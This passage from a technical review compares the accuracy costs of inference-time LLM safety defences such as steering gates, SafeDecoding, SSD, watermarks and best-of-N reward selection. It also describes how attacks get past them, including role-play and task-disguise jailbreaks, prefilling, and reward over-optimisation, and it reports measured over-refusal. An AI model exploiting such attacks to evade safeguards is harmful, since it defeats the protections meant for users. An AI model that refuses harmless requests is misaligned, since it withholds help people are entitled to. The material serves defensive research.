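| Contrastive addition, scaled | 9.8 | 73.0 | 3.5 | 51.8 |

On Qwen, AlphaSteer lost 1.5 MMLU points and still left more toxicity than a scaled steering method that lost 1.2. This only mildly challenges Sheng and colleagues' finding that AlphaSteer barely reduces performance, because another scaled method lost just as much on Qwen. On Gemma, AlphaSteer lost 0.2 points while scaled contrastive addition lost 1.3. The experiments also used only 32 examples of each kind of text. AlphaSteer has to learn a matrix with millions of entries in a model of this size, and Ferrando de las Morenas and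 colleagues argue that it overfits when examples are scarce.

The selection rule let each method lose some MMLU accuracy to reduce toxicity further, so the main comparison is how much toxicity each removed. Scaling helped contrastive addition remove more toxicity on both models, but it didn't recover any MMLU accuracy. A developer could instead use the same gate to keep toxicity at the same level and lose less ability.

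Fereidouni and colleagues go further and choose which coordinates of the activation to steer. Their method, GAPS, keeps an existing gate such as CAST's or the scaled one and adds two more tests:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, g(h)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h)\big) \odot v$$

Here ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, and both $m$ terms are lists of ones and zeros. $m^{\text{sep}}$ is fixed in advance and keeps only coordinates whose values reliably differ between wanted and unwanted text. The other list, $m^{\text{post}}$, changes with each token and keeps only coordinates whose current value is more typical of unwanted text than of wanted text. Suppose a coordinate averages 4 in toxic text and 1 in harmless text, with the same spread in both. GAPS would steer it at 3.5 but not at 1.5.

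With a fixed limit on lost ability, scaled steering lowered the share of toxic continuations by Gemma-3 4B from 6.52 to 3.52 percent, and adding GAPS lowered it to 0.48 percent. Its added tests also preserved more of Gemma's MMLU performance at the same level of toxicity, but made little difference to MMLU on Qwen-3 1.7B over most of the range. Fereidouni and colleagues measured MMLU by the probability the model gave to the correct option, so their results don't directly show how many more questions a model would get wrong.

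### Harmful prompts that get through

A gate that turns steering off for harmless prompts will usually turn it off for some harmful ones too. O'Brien and colleagues proposed and did an initial study of a conditional variant of their refusal steering, in which a prompt classifier determines when to steer. Many products already run such classifiers. One option is to steer only when the classifier is uncertain about a prompt.

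Their figures for constant steering of Phi-3 Mini allow a rough estimate of the trade-off from adding a gate. The lighter clamp raises the refusal rate on harmful Wild Guard requests from 58.3 to 90.7 percent. If a gate missed one in five of these requests, the rate would be 0.8 × 90.7 + 0.2 × 58.3, or about 84 percent. If it fired on 2 percent of harmless requests, wrongful refusals would fall from 40.6 percent under constant steering to about 7 percent. The 84 percent figure is probably too high, because a request disguised well enough to fool the gate's classifier is also more likely to fool the model.

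CAST's effectiveness on Qwen2.5-7B varied widely between types of attack. The model resisted 25 percent of attacks from AIM, a well-known role-play prompt, both with and without CAST, as would happen if the gate never fired on them. With CAST, it resisted every attack from ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside an innocent-looking task such as improving a piece of code. The same gate apparently fired on every maths problem, and raising the threshold to prevent that would have let even more attacks through.

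AlphaSteer helped much less on a different set of harmful prompts. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on harmful instructions from seven categories, including drugs, self-harm and privacy. The unsteered model responded safely to 72.4 percent of them. CAST lowered this to 69.1 percent, AlphaSteer raised it to 77.1 percent, and constant contrastive addition raised it to 87.1 percent. AlphaSteer's gain was 4.7 points, whereas in Sheng and colleagues' tests it raised the same model's resistance to jailbreaks by 44 points. One possible reason is that plainly worded harmful questions produce activations closer to those of harmless questions than jailbreak prompts do, so the projection removes more of them.

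Wang and colleagues' own method, CAM-Steer, is designed for prompts that involve several kinds of harm at once, such as a request for help with fraud that also invades someone's privacy. For each category $k$, it compares the activation, scaled to length one and written $z$, with an average unsafe example $u_k$ and an average safe example $s_k$:

$$w_k = \text{clip}\left(\frac{(z \cdot u_k - z \cdot s_k) - a_k}{b_k},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

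The clip function keeps the risk score $w_k$ between 0 and 1. The constant $a_k$ sets the point at which the score starts to rise, and $b_k$ sets how quickly it rises. CAM-Steer combines the categories' safety directions in proportion to their scores, then rotates the activation towards the result. Higher scores produce a larger rotation, by an angle $\theta$:

$$h' = \lVert h\rVert\,(\cos\theta\; z + \sin\theta\; d)$$

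Here $d$ is the combined direction, at right angles to $z$. Rotation preserves the activation's length, so a moderate rotation doesn't overwhelm the rest of the activation as adding a large vector can. After a 30-degree rotation, the original component keeps 87 percent of its size. CAM-Steer also acts only on the last token of the prompt, so it doesn't intervene again while the model writes a solution.

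Steering only when needed raised Llama's share of safe responses to 92.7 percent, more than constant steering did. The model also answered 96.0 percent of harmless XSTest requests, compared with 85.0 percent under constant contrastive addition. Wang and colleagues used separate data to build the directions, choose the settings and run the final tests, so these results avoid the selection problem in the capping experiments.

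Wang and colleagues also report that the gate fired on none of the harmless benchmark questions with Qwen3-8B, 3.78 percent with Llama 3.1 8B, and 16.17 percent with Gemma-2-9B. If each false alarm lowered scores by 12.5 points, as O'Brien and colleagues' clamp did, the average losses would be 0, 0.5 and 2.0 points. They saw no loss in reasoning or coding even on Gemma, because most false alarms had low risk scores and produced only small rotations.

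Testing for more categories of harm makes false alarms more likely. If each of seven tests fired on 2 percent of harmless prompts, up to 14 percent of those prompts could trigger at least one. A developer who adds categories therefore needs either tests that fire less readily, which will miss more harmful prompts, or corrections weak enough to do little damage when a test is wrong.

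## What do logit penalties and expert-guided token scores cost?

Logit penalties and expert blending do little harm when the model gives one token most of the probability, and the most harm when the probability is spread over several tokens and only one is right. Measured losses on GSM8K range from a fraction of a point to about 13 points. Much of this variation depends on how many tokens the intervention affects and how capable the second model used in blending is.

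### Penalties on listed words

Since a logit penalty $b$ multiplies a token's odds by $e^{-b}$, a listed token with probability $p$ falls to the following value if no other likely token is on the list:

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-b}}{p\,e^{-b} + 1 - p}$$

A logit penalty of 2 lowers a probability of 0.9 to about 0.55, and a probability of 0.1 to about 0.015. Suppose a harmless task needs the penalized word in ten places, and the model assigns it a probability of 0.9 each time. Without the penalty, the chance of getting all ten right is $0.9^{10}$, about 35 percent. With the penalty, it is $0.55^{10}$, about 0.25 percent.

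A word list aimed at violence can therefore ruin a script that uses `kill` to end ten stalled processes. The real drop would probably be smaller, because a model that has written `kill` once assigns it a higher probability the next time. If that probability is 0.999, the same penalty lowers it to 0.993, which still gives a 93 percent chance of ten correct uses.

The formula also shows why penalties give weak protection. A word the model would rarely have used becomes about seven times rarer, but a word with probability 0.9 still appears more than half the time. In a harmful answer, the dangerous word may well be one the model is very likely to choose. A penalty large enough to block such words acts as a hard mask in practice.

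The effect of a logit penalty also depends on the decoding rule, so two products with the same model and word list can behave differently. Under greedy decoding, a penalty changes the output only if it drops the listed token below another token. A token with probability 0.9 is at least 2.2 logits above the next most likely token, so a penalty of 2 changes nothing. With the same penalty, a sampling decoder would choose a different token almost half the time.

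There is some direct evidence that repetition penalties harm reasoning. These penalties lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared, or forbid the model from repeating a sequence of several tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) switched them off for mathematics in *Distilling the Thought, Watermarking the Answer* because preliminary runs showed that they significantly reduced accuracy. A solution has to repeat its numbers and variable names, so a rule against repetition penalizes correct tokens. For banned words, the closest measurement is still the film-review test by Nguyen and colleagues.

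### Blending in an expert

A word list treats a token the same way in every context. A second model can instead judge each token from the text so far. DExperts, which Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses two small models, an expert fine-tuned on wanted text and an anti-expert fine-tuned on unwanted text. At every token it adds the difference between their logits, $z^+$ and $z^-$, to the main model's logits $z$:

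$$z' = z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)$$

If the expert gives an insult a logit of 1 and the anti-expert gives it 4, then setting $\alpha = 1$ lowers the insult's score by 3. The score of a digit that gets the same logit from both is unaffected. Small models are bad at arithmetic, but much of that weakness should cancel out when the expert and anti-expert share it. This cancellation doesn't happen when a single small expert is blended in.

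In *SafeDecoding*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by using an expert as large as the main model. They gave the model 36 harmful requests, kept the answers that GPT-4 judged effective refusals, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on them. The decoder chooses only among tokens that rank high in both models and scores each one by $p_b + \alpha(p_e - p_b)$, a mixture of the original probability $p_b$ and the expert probability $p_e$.

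The paper sets $\alpha$ to 3, which pushes the scores well past the expert's probabilities. Suppose a jailbreak makes the original model give "Sure" 0.7 and "I" (as in "I cannot") 0.1, while the expert gives the reverse. "Sure" then scores 0.7 − 1.8 = −1.1 and "I" scores 0.1 + 1.8 = 1.9, so the answer opens with a refusal. On an arithmetic question the two models should mostly agree, so the blend changes little.

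### Why SafeDecoding stops after two tokens

SafeDecoding blends only the first two tokens of the answer. Xu and colleagues chose this limit because blending every token could make the model too cautious and slow it down. They relied on an earlier finding from jailbreak research that a model made to open with agreement will usually continue with harmful content.

The limit also protects reasoning, because the original model writes alone from the third token on and the expert can affect the rest of a solution only through the first two tokens. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the time per token rose by 3 percent on Llama 2 and 7 percent on Vicuna, an older chat model with weak safety training. On MT-Bench, where a judge model rates answers out of 10 in eight areas including mathematics and coding, scores fell from 6.38 to 6.07 for Llama 2 and from 6.70 to 6.63 for Vicuna. These scores are averages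 across all eight areas, so the loss in mathematics could be larger.

Results from later GSM8K tests vary more. *SafeInfer* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2024) reports that SafeDecoding lowered Llama-2-7B's score only from 22.3 to 22.0 percent. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) reports a drop of 1.3 points on the same model but 9.1 points on Vicuna. Changing two tokens could cause a loss that large if they determine the form of the answer, for example by making the model give the final number before any working.

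SafeDecoding also raises over-refusal, but the measured increase depends on how answers are scored. On XSTest with Llama-2-7B, Banerjee and colleagues report an increase from 17.8 to 80.3 percent. Wang and colleagues report an increase from 20.0 to 28.4 percent when a judge model reads the answers, but from 26.8 to 65.6 percent when a program searches them for refusal phrases. The gap between Wang and colleagues' two results suggests that many answers opened with an apology and then helped, which might happen when an intervention controls only the start of an answer.

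The same switch can happen on harmful requests. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of 250 responses first refused and then complied. A prefilling attack exploits the limit more directly by supplying the first words of a harmful answer and letting the model continue. Wang and colleagues found that an attack supplying 20 tokens succeeded 34.2 percent of the time on undefended Llama-2-7B and 34.5 percent with SafeDecoding. Restricting the blend to the opening therefore gives up its protection once a harmful answer has begun.

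### Subtracting an unsafe model

SafeInfer (Banerjee et al.) combines a steering vector with a correction to the token probabilities. It derives the vector from harmful questions with safe answers and adds it at layer 9. The correction uses a second model, fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions with harmful answers. At each token, the decoder takes the higher of the two models' probabilities for every candidate, rescales these values to add up to one, and subtracts 0.99 times the result from the steered model's probabilities.

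Suppose the steered model assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "Sorry", 0.1 to "Sure" and 0.3 to all other tokens, while the unsafe model assigns 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. The higher of the two values in each case is 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which rescale to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. After the subtraction, "Sorry" scores about 0.20 and "Sure" about −0.30. The two models should nearly agree on arithmetic. Where they agree exactly, every score shrinks to a hundredth of its original value and the ranking stays the same.

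This may explain why SafeInfer reduced performance so little even though it can act throughout the answer. GSM8K accuracy fell from 22.3 to 22.1 percent on Llama-2-7B and from 51.9 to 51.5 percent on Mistral 7B. MMLU scores fell by about 0.4 points on each model. Over-refusal on XSTest rose from 17.8 to 20.1 percent on Llama 2 and stayed at 5.2 percent on Mistral. The share of harmful answers to AdvBench, a set of plainly worded dangerous requests, fell from 20.0 to 2.7 percent on Llama 2.

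Hu and colleagues tested a form of contrastive decoding that subtracts logits instead, and it ruined answers at a coefficient of 1. At that coefficient, if the two models agree, the subtraction gives every token the same score and the output becomes close to random. The choice of formula can affect answers more than the size of the coefficient.

Banerjee and colleagues set their steering vector to the strength at which over-refusal and attack success on Llama 2 were both lowest, so a less carefully tuned system could do worse. SafeInfer also has to run a second model of similar size. Banerjee and colleagues recovered some of the lost speed with speculative sampling, in which a faster process drafts several tokens and the full process checks them together.

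### A small expert that watches the whole answer

Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) uses the same method with a much smaller expert. Wang and colleagues trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. TinyLlama drafts three tokens at a time, and the large model processes all three in one pass. The decoder then samples from a blend of the two models' probabilities and keeps the drafted tokens that match the sampled ones.

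After every seven tokens, SSD calculates how many of the expert's draft tokens the large model accepted. Frequent agreement suggests a harmless request, so the decoder favours tokens that both models rank highly and uses a low blending weight (0.3 on Llama 2). If the large model's top-ranked tokens are missing from the shared list, the decoder uses that model's candidates instead. When the models often disagree, the request may be harmful, so the decoder considers tokens that either model ranks highly and raises the weight to 0.8.

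Because SSD can intervene at any point, it lowered the success rate of the 20-token prefilling attack on Llama-2-7B from 34.2 to 5.8 percent. Over-refusal, as scored by the judge model, rose by less than a point. Time per token fell by 11 percent on Llama-2-7B and 29 percent on Llama-2-13B.

SSD lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a test of arithmetic problems, by 2.2 points on Llama-2-7B, 5.8 on Llama-2-13B and 6.6 on Llama 3.1 8B. Its expert, TinyLlama, solves very few of these problems, and even at a weight of 0.3 it can change which token ranks first when the large model's top scores are close. For example, if the large model gives the right digit a score of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.4, while TinyLlama gives them 0.1 and 0.8, the blended scores are 0.38 for the right digit and 0.52 for the wrong one.

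Shen and colleagues try to stop these unnecessary corrections with a gate called Neuron-Guided Safe Decoding. The "neuron" is not part of the language model. It is a single running total, borrowed from simple models of nerve cells, that tracks how much the main model and a small safety expert disagree. At each token the program computes

$$I_t = \tfrac12 \sum_y |p_b(y) - p_e(y)|, \qquad v_t = \left(1 - \tfrac1\tau\right)v_{t-1} + I_t$$

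where $y$ runs over the vocabulary and $\tau$ controls how slowly the total fades. If $v_t$ reaches a threshold, the program blends in the expert for that token and resets the total. With $\tau = 2$ and a threshold of 1, three disagreements of 0.6 in a row give totals of 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so the gate opens at the third. A single disagreement of 0.9 followed by agreement never opens it.

Before answering, the main model also rates the request from 0 to 10 on four kinds of risk. The blending weight is 0.9 if the combined rating is above 5, and 0.1 otherwise. A harmless maths problem should therefore get only a slight correction even when the gate opens.

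The table gives the GSM8K scores in percent. Wang and colleagues used ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap, while Shen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge correctness, so only scores within a row are comparable.

| Test and model | No defence | SafeDecoding | SSD | Neuron gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | 15.9 | 14.6 | 13.7 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama-2-13B | 32.3 | 31.5 | 26.5 | – |
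| Wang and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 24.6 | 15.5 | 22.4 | – |
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.8 | – | 75.2 | – |
| Shen and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | 21.5 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 17.8 |
| Shen and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5 | 68.7 | 69.1 | 78.8 |
| Shen and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 93.2 | 82.3 | 93.3 | 93.3 |

Shen and colleagues describe SafeDecoding as correcting every token, although the original method corrects only the first two. If they ran it that way, their losses of 11 to 13 points show the harm that stopping after two tokens normally prevents. But Vicuna also lost 9 points in Wang and colleagues' test, so the limit doesn't fully prevent losses.

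The neuron gate kept most of the reasoning ability and still resisted prefilling. On Vicuna, it lowered the success rate of the 20-token attack from 67.3 to 3.9 percent, while SSD lowered it to 32.1 percent. On XSTest, Llama's error rate rose from 15.6 percent to 21.8 percent with the gate and 31.6 percent with SSD. Shen and colleagues counted mistakes on both harmful and harmless requests as errors. Generation ran at 17.8 tokens per second with the gate and 17.0 with SSD, but without an undefended baseline, the slowdown from the gate is unknown.

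Blending can also keep an answer from ending properly. Shen and colleagues show SSD repeating "I cannot fulfill your request" over and over, and attribute this to the correction changing the probability of the end-of-text token. They added a rule that cuts off generation soon after a refusal.

Retraining can reduce task performance far more than blending does. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B directly to recover from harmful openings, its GSM8K score fell from 81.8 to 10.3 percent, compared with 75.2 percent under SSD. They tested one fine-tuning recipe, so the result doesn't show that safety training in general causes such a large drop.

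### Watermarks as a test of logit bias

Text watermarking changes token choices to mark where a text came from. It shows what happens when a bias that ignores meaning acts on thousands of tokens, although it doesn't target harmful content. In the best-known method, KGW, a secret rule splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list based on the preceding text. The decoder adds a bonus, often 2, to the logit of every green token.

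Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an ordinary 200-token text should contain about 100. A count of 130 is more than four standard deviations above that, which is strong evidence of the watermark.

Adding 2 to the logits of green tokens has the same effect as subtracting 2 from those of red tokens. If the right token is red and has a probability of 0.9, its probability falls to 0.55 when all the alternatives are green, and to about 0.68 when green tokens make up half of the alternatives' probability. This rarely matters in ordinary prose, where "session" can replace "meeting", but a date, a dosage or the result of a sum usually has no acceptable substitute.

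Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, measured how watermarking affects factual accuracy, using 1,000 questions whose answers were in a supplied passage. They adjusted six watermarks until a detector caught 90 percent of marked texts while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unmarked ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell by 12.9 points with KGW, 6.8 with DiPmark, 3.7 with Gumbel-Max and 2.7 with a version of Google's SynthID. KGW's loss was 2.1 points when the detector caught half the marked texts and 22.3 points when it caught 98 percent. Accuracy fell more for numbers and dates than for other facts.

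Some of the damage happens before the model reaches the fact, because Ye and colleagues found that earlier altered words make the model pay less attention to the part of the passage that contains the answer. The model paid less attention to this evidence when the same question came later in the output. Exempting factual tokens from the watermark reduced KGW's loss from 12.9 to 2.4 points at the same detection rate. Earlier changes caused most of the remaining loss and became the main source of error after about 70 tokens. Also strengthening attention to the evidence reduced the loss to 0.9 points.

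### Conflicting results for reasoning and SynthID

Liu and colleagues found much smaller losses from KGW in mathematics. With a bonus of 2, Qwen3-32B fell from 70.0 to 69.2 percent on AIME and from 94.0 to 93.0 percent on GSM8K. A capable model is nearly certain of most tokens in a calculation, so a bonus of 2 barely changes their probabilities. Long solutions also give a detector more tokens to count, so a small bonus is enough for detection. Ye and colleagues' answers were probably much shorter, so detection would have required a larger bonus.

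ReasonMark watermarks only the final answer. The paper that introduces it reports that a model using it scored 69.9 percent on AIME, almost the same as without a watermark. As with constrained decoding, keeping the intervention out of the reasoning protects accuracy, but here it also leaves the reasoning trace unmarked.

The two papers' results differ most on SynthID. It reduced factual accuracy the least in Ye and colleagues' tests, but in Liu and colleagues' tests it did the most damage of twelve existing watermarks, lowering Qwen3-32B to 52.3 percent on AIME and 90.5 percent on GSM8K. Greater detectability doesn't explain the loss, because SynthID was harder to detect than KGW in Liu and colleagues' tests.

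SynthID draws tokens from the model's own probabilities and holds a tournament between them, in which the token with the higher secret score wins each match. If the right token has a probability of 0.9, both draws in a match are right 81 percent of the time, and exactly one is right 18 percent of the time. The right token's probability after the match is 0.99 if its secret score is higher and 0.81 if it is lower, which averages 0.9. A watermark that preserves probabilities on average shouldn't lose 18 points on average. The tested version may have used settings that distort the probabilities, or it may have reused the same secret scores whenever a phrase recurred, as phrases often do in mathematics.

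Google's own evidence suggests little or no loss. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Dathathri and colleagues tested a watermark in a live experiment on nearly 20 million responses from Gemini, Google's chatbot, and found no loss of quality in users' feedback. This is by far the largest test discussed here, and it used real requests. But users who rate an answer seldom check every figure, and most requests aren't competition mathematics. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't notice the watermark, but weaker evidence that the watermark never changes a number.

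A watermark can also disturb safety behaviour. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) found that watermarking disrupted alignment in seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. The paper also cites earlier work in which watermarking lowered accuracy on various tasks by 10 to 20 percent.

Computer code should be especially sensitive to watermarking, because grammar often leaves only one valid next token. For example, a normal Python loop needs an opening bracket after `for i in range`. SWEET, a watermark designed for code, therefore adds the bonus only where the model's probabilities are spread over several tokens. It lowered Qwen3-32B's GSM8K score by 0.3 points, compared with 1.0 for KGW. However, Ye and colleagues found that at equal detectability, SWEET reduced factual accuracy by 15.0 points and KGW by 12.9. SWEET marks fewer tokens, so it has to bias each of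 them more strongly to be as detectable. Both comparisons used text or arithmetic, so they don't show how many programs a watermark would break.

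## What do reward guidance, search and rollback cost?

Reward methods score a piece of text and make high-scoring text more likely, whereas expert mixing compares the token probabilities of two models. Real scores are imperfect, and a model can lose most of its accuracy when a method optimizes one too strongly. A perfect score would only add computing time on harmless tasks. Rollback systems and streaming classifiers avoid much of the risk to accuracy because they leave text alone unless a monitor flags it.

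### The shared target

Suppose a reward $r(x,y)$ measures how safe answer $y$ is for prompt $x$. The developer wants a high average reward but also wants the model to stay close to its original behaviour. The best compromise multiplies each answer's original probability by the exponential of its reward over a temperature $\beta$:

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ rescales the results to add up to one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the optimal tilted distribution. No other distribution earns a higher average reward at the same distance from the original model, where distance means the KL divergence:

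$$D = \sum_y q(y)\,\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

This is the average logarithm of the factor by which guidance changes an answer's probability, taken over the answers the guided model $q$ writes. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 30 percent of the time and a harmless one 70 percent of the time, and their rewards are 0 and 1 respectively. The harmful share falls to 14 percent at $\beta = 1$ and below 1 percent at $\beta = 0.25$, while a high $\beta$ leaves both shares almost unchanged.

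If two answers have the same reward, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same amount, so their relative odds don't change. A reward that gave every harmless answer the same score would therefore leave arithmetic unchanged, however strong the guidance. Capability losses come from rewards that vary among harmless answers for bad reasons, and from approximating the formula. Approximation is unavoidable because computing $Z(x)$ would mean scoring every possible answer.

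### Scoring tokens as the model writes

One shortcut applies the reward at each token. ARGS, which Khanov and colleagues introduced in 2024, appends each of the language model's most likely next tokens to the text so far and scores each result with a reward model. It then adds a multiple of that reward to the language model's score for that token.

A reward model usually learns from finished answers, so its scores for partial answers may be unreliable. The exact rule would multiply each token's probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over all the ways the model might finish the answer after that token. The correction for constrained decoding has the same form, with the chance of finishing with a valid output as the multiplier. Controlled decoding comes closer to the exact rule by training a separate scorer to predict the final reward from a partial answer, but that prediction can be wrong.

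Token scoring is also expensive. With ten candidates at each step, a 500-token answer needs 5,000 reward scores.

In Hu and colleagues' tests with Qwen2.5-7B, applying ARGS to every token also did little to reduce harmful answers. Even at the highest weight they tried, 11.59 percent of answers were harmful, compared with 12.28 percent without any intervention.

More elaborate searches, such as Monte Carlo tree search, explore many continuations before committing to one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) points out that most of these algorithms are designed to maximise a fixed reward without accounting for any mismatch between that reward and real performance. A better search may therefore only find more outputs that the reward wrongly scores highly.

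### Choosing the best of N answers

In best-of-N sampling, the model writes $N$ answers, a reward model scores complete answers rather than fragments, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Writing $N$ answers takes $N$ times as much computation as writing one, although the model can write them in parallel.

There is a simple limit on how far this moves the model. Let $u$ be the share of the model's possible answers that score lower than a given answer. If no two answers tie, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. With $N = 16$, the highest-scoring answers become 16 times as likely, while a median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of the multiplier over the chosen answers gives

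$$D \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

At $N = 16$ this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats. At $N = 512$ it is 5.24. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula is close to the true divergence when $N$ is small compared with the number of possible outputs. With fewer possible outputs, the true divergence levels off as $N$ grows. For a model with only two equally likely answers, it can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is.

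Each further nat of drift takes about 2.7 times as many samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound, and compares best-of-N with the ideal policy at a drift of $\Delta$ by setting $N = e^\Delta$. A drift of 5 nats therefore requires about 148 answers to every prompt.

The bound on drift is the same whether the reward raises accuracy, lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model has an 80 percent chance of solving each problem in a maths set, and the reward picks one of 16 independently drawn answers to each. A reward that always ranked right answers above wrong ones would raise accuracy to nearly 100 percent, while one that always ranked wrong answers higher would lower it to 2.8 percent. A reward unrelated to correctness would leave it at 80 percent.

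A reward that measures only safety may score a refusal at least as high as a correct solution, because a refusal is perfectly safe. If a model refuses a harmless request 5 percent of the time and the reward always ranks refusals first, best-of-16 returns a refusal 56 percent of the time. A developer can avoid this by rewarding helpfulness as well, but the reward then has to measure both safety and helpfulness correctly.

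### Pushing an imperfect reward too far

A reward model can score nearly every answer accurately and still fail when a method searches hard for the highest score. Suppose 80 percent of a model's answers are right and get a middling score, 19 percent are wrong and get a low score, and 1 percent are wrong but get the highest score because they have some feature that the reward model overrates.

| Answers sampled | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 512 |
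|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (percent) | 80 | 96 | 85 | 53 | 0.6 |

Sampling a few answers helps because at least one is usually right, and they rarely include a wrong answer that the reward model scores too highly. With 512 samples, such an answer almost always appears, and the reward model ranks it first.

This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four ways true quality can change as a developer optimises harder for reward: it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Under the paper's assumptions there is at most one turning point, so the best setting is fairly easy to find if the developer can measure true quality. The setting may be $N$ or, in a variant that picks among the $N$ answers at random but favours higher rewards, how strongly it favours them.

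*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured accuracy on GSM8K using Llama 3.2 3B and a reward model trained on human preferences. As $N$ increased, accuracy rose to a peak of 79.3 percent, then fell to 71.5 percent at $N = 512$.

They also tested a remedy. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers. On an unusual answer its predictions are poor, and the size of the error becomes a penalty:

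$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - T(x,y)\rVert^2$$

where $T$ is the actual activation, $P$ the prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the choice is. The table gives accuracy in percent. BigBench-Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Test | Reward alone, best N | Reward alone, N = 512 | Reward minus penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
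| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two tests, ignoring the reward and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer worked better than any rule that used the reward, even though the small network was trained only on GSM8K answers. The reward model's scores were apparently of no use on those problems. Many BigBench-Hard questions offer a short list of options, so 1.7 percent is far worse than guessing. The reward model probably gave its highest scores to responses that contained no usable answer.

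Another approach limits how far the whole distribution of chosen answers can drift. Yu and colleagues consider this too conservative because it holds back good unusual answers along with bad ones.

Their reward model judged general quality, so these results don't directly measure how a safety reward affects task performance. They do show that raising $N$ to make a model safer could lower its accuracy on harmless tasks.

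### Selecting for safety and scoring the maths

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, address that question more directly. They fine-tuned six small student models on safety reasoning written by seven larger or more capable teachers, which gave 42 pairs. The students still gave some harmful answers, which Pathmanathan and Huang suspected were left over from the original models. They therefore sampled eight answers and kept the one that looked least like the original model's work. To find it, they ran each answer through the student as it was before and after fine-tuning, and chose the answer for which the two versions' layer 12 activations at the last token had the lowest cosine similarity.

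Averaged over the 42 pairs, the rule cut the number of successful attacks by 28 to 35 percent on three sets of harmful prompts. GSM8K scores fell by 7.6 percent (about 3 points) and scores on part of MMLU fell by 11.4 percent (about 4 points). Pathmanathan and Huang call this loss minimal, but results varied widely between pairs. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for the model's first answer, then for the selected one. DAN is one of the three sets of harmful prompts.

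| Student and teacher | DAN attacks that succeeded | GSM8K | MMLU subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 24.5 → 20.1 | 20.0 → 27.3 | 12.6 → 10.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 25.3 → 14.4 | 17.2 → 2.9 | 25.0 → 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 13.6 → 3.5 | 84.3 → 82.2 | 59.8 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, QwQ-32B | 45.1 → 36.6 | 67.8 → 73.1 | 58.7 → 61.3 |

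In the first row, selecting for safety oddly made the model better at arithmetic and worse at multiple-choice questions. It solved 96 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, which is too many to be luck. It got 25 fewer of the 966 MMLU questions right, which could be chance.

Both MMLU scores are well below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so the model must often have failed to give a readable choice. Its score therefore depends heavily on whether a response ends properly. The likely cause is training on a weak teacher's reasoning, since Pathmanathan and Huang found that the smallest teachers damaged their students' general ability most. With so many broken responses in each batch of eight, almost any selection rule will change the score. The same model scored 2.0 percent on GSM8K with another of their rules. The layer-12 rule uses only the last token, so it may have favoured maths responses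 that ended in a proper answer without doing the same for multiple choice. This explanation is a guess, as Pathmanathan and Huang don't offer one.

The third row is more worrying for a developer, because that model worked well to begin with. It kept nearly all its accuracy in arithmetic but lost 16 points on MMLU, so a test of arithmetic alone would have missed most of the damage. Activation steering in Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite pattern.

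Selecting for confidence had nearly the opposite effect. When Pathmanathan and Huang chose the answer the model was most certain of, GSM8K scores rose by 6 percent of their original value, but successful attacks rose by 46 to 87 percent.

### Going back to rewrite

Best-of-N discards whole answers, while a rollback system rewrites only the part that went wrong. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) describes RAIN, a rollback system in which the model evaluates its own text during generation and rewinds. RAIN needs no separate reward model, but the evaluations take extra passes through the main model.

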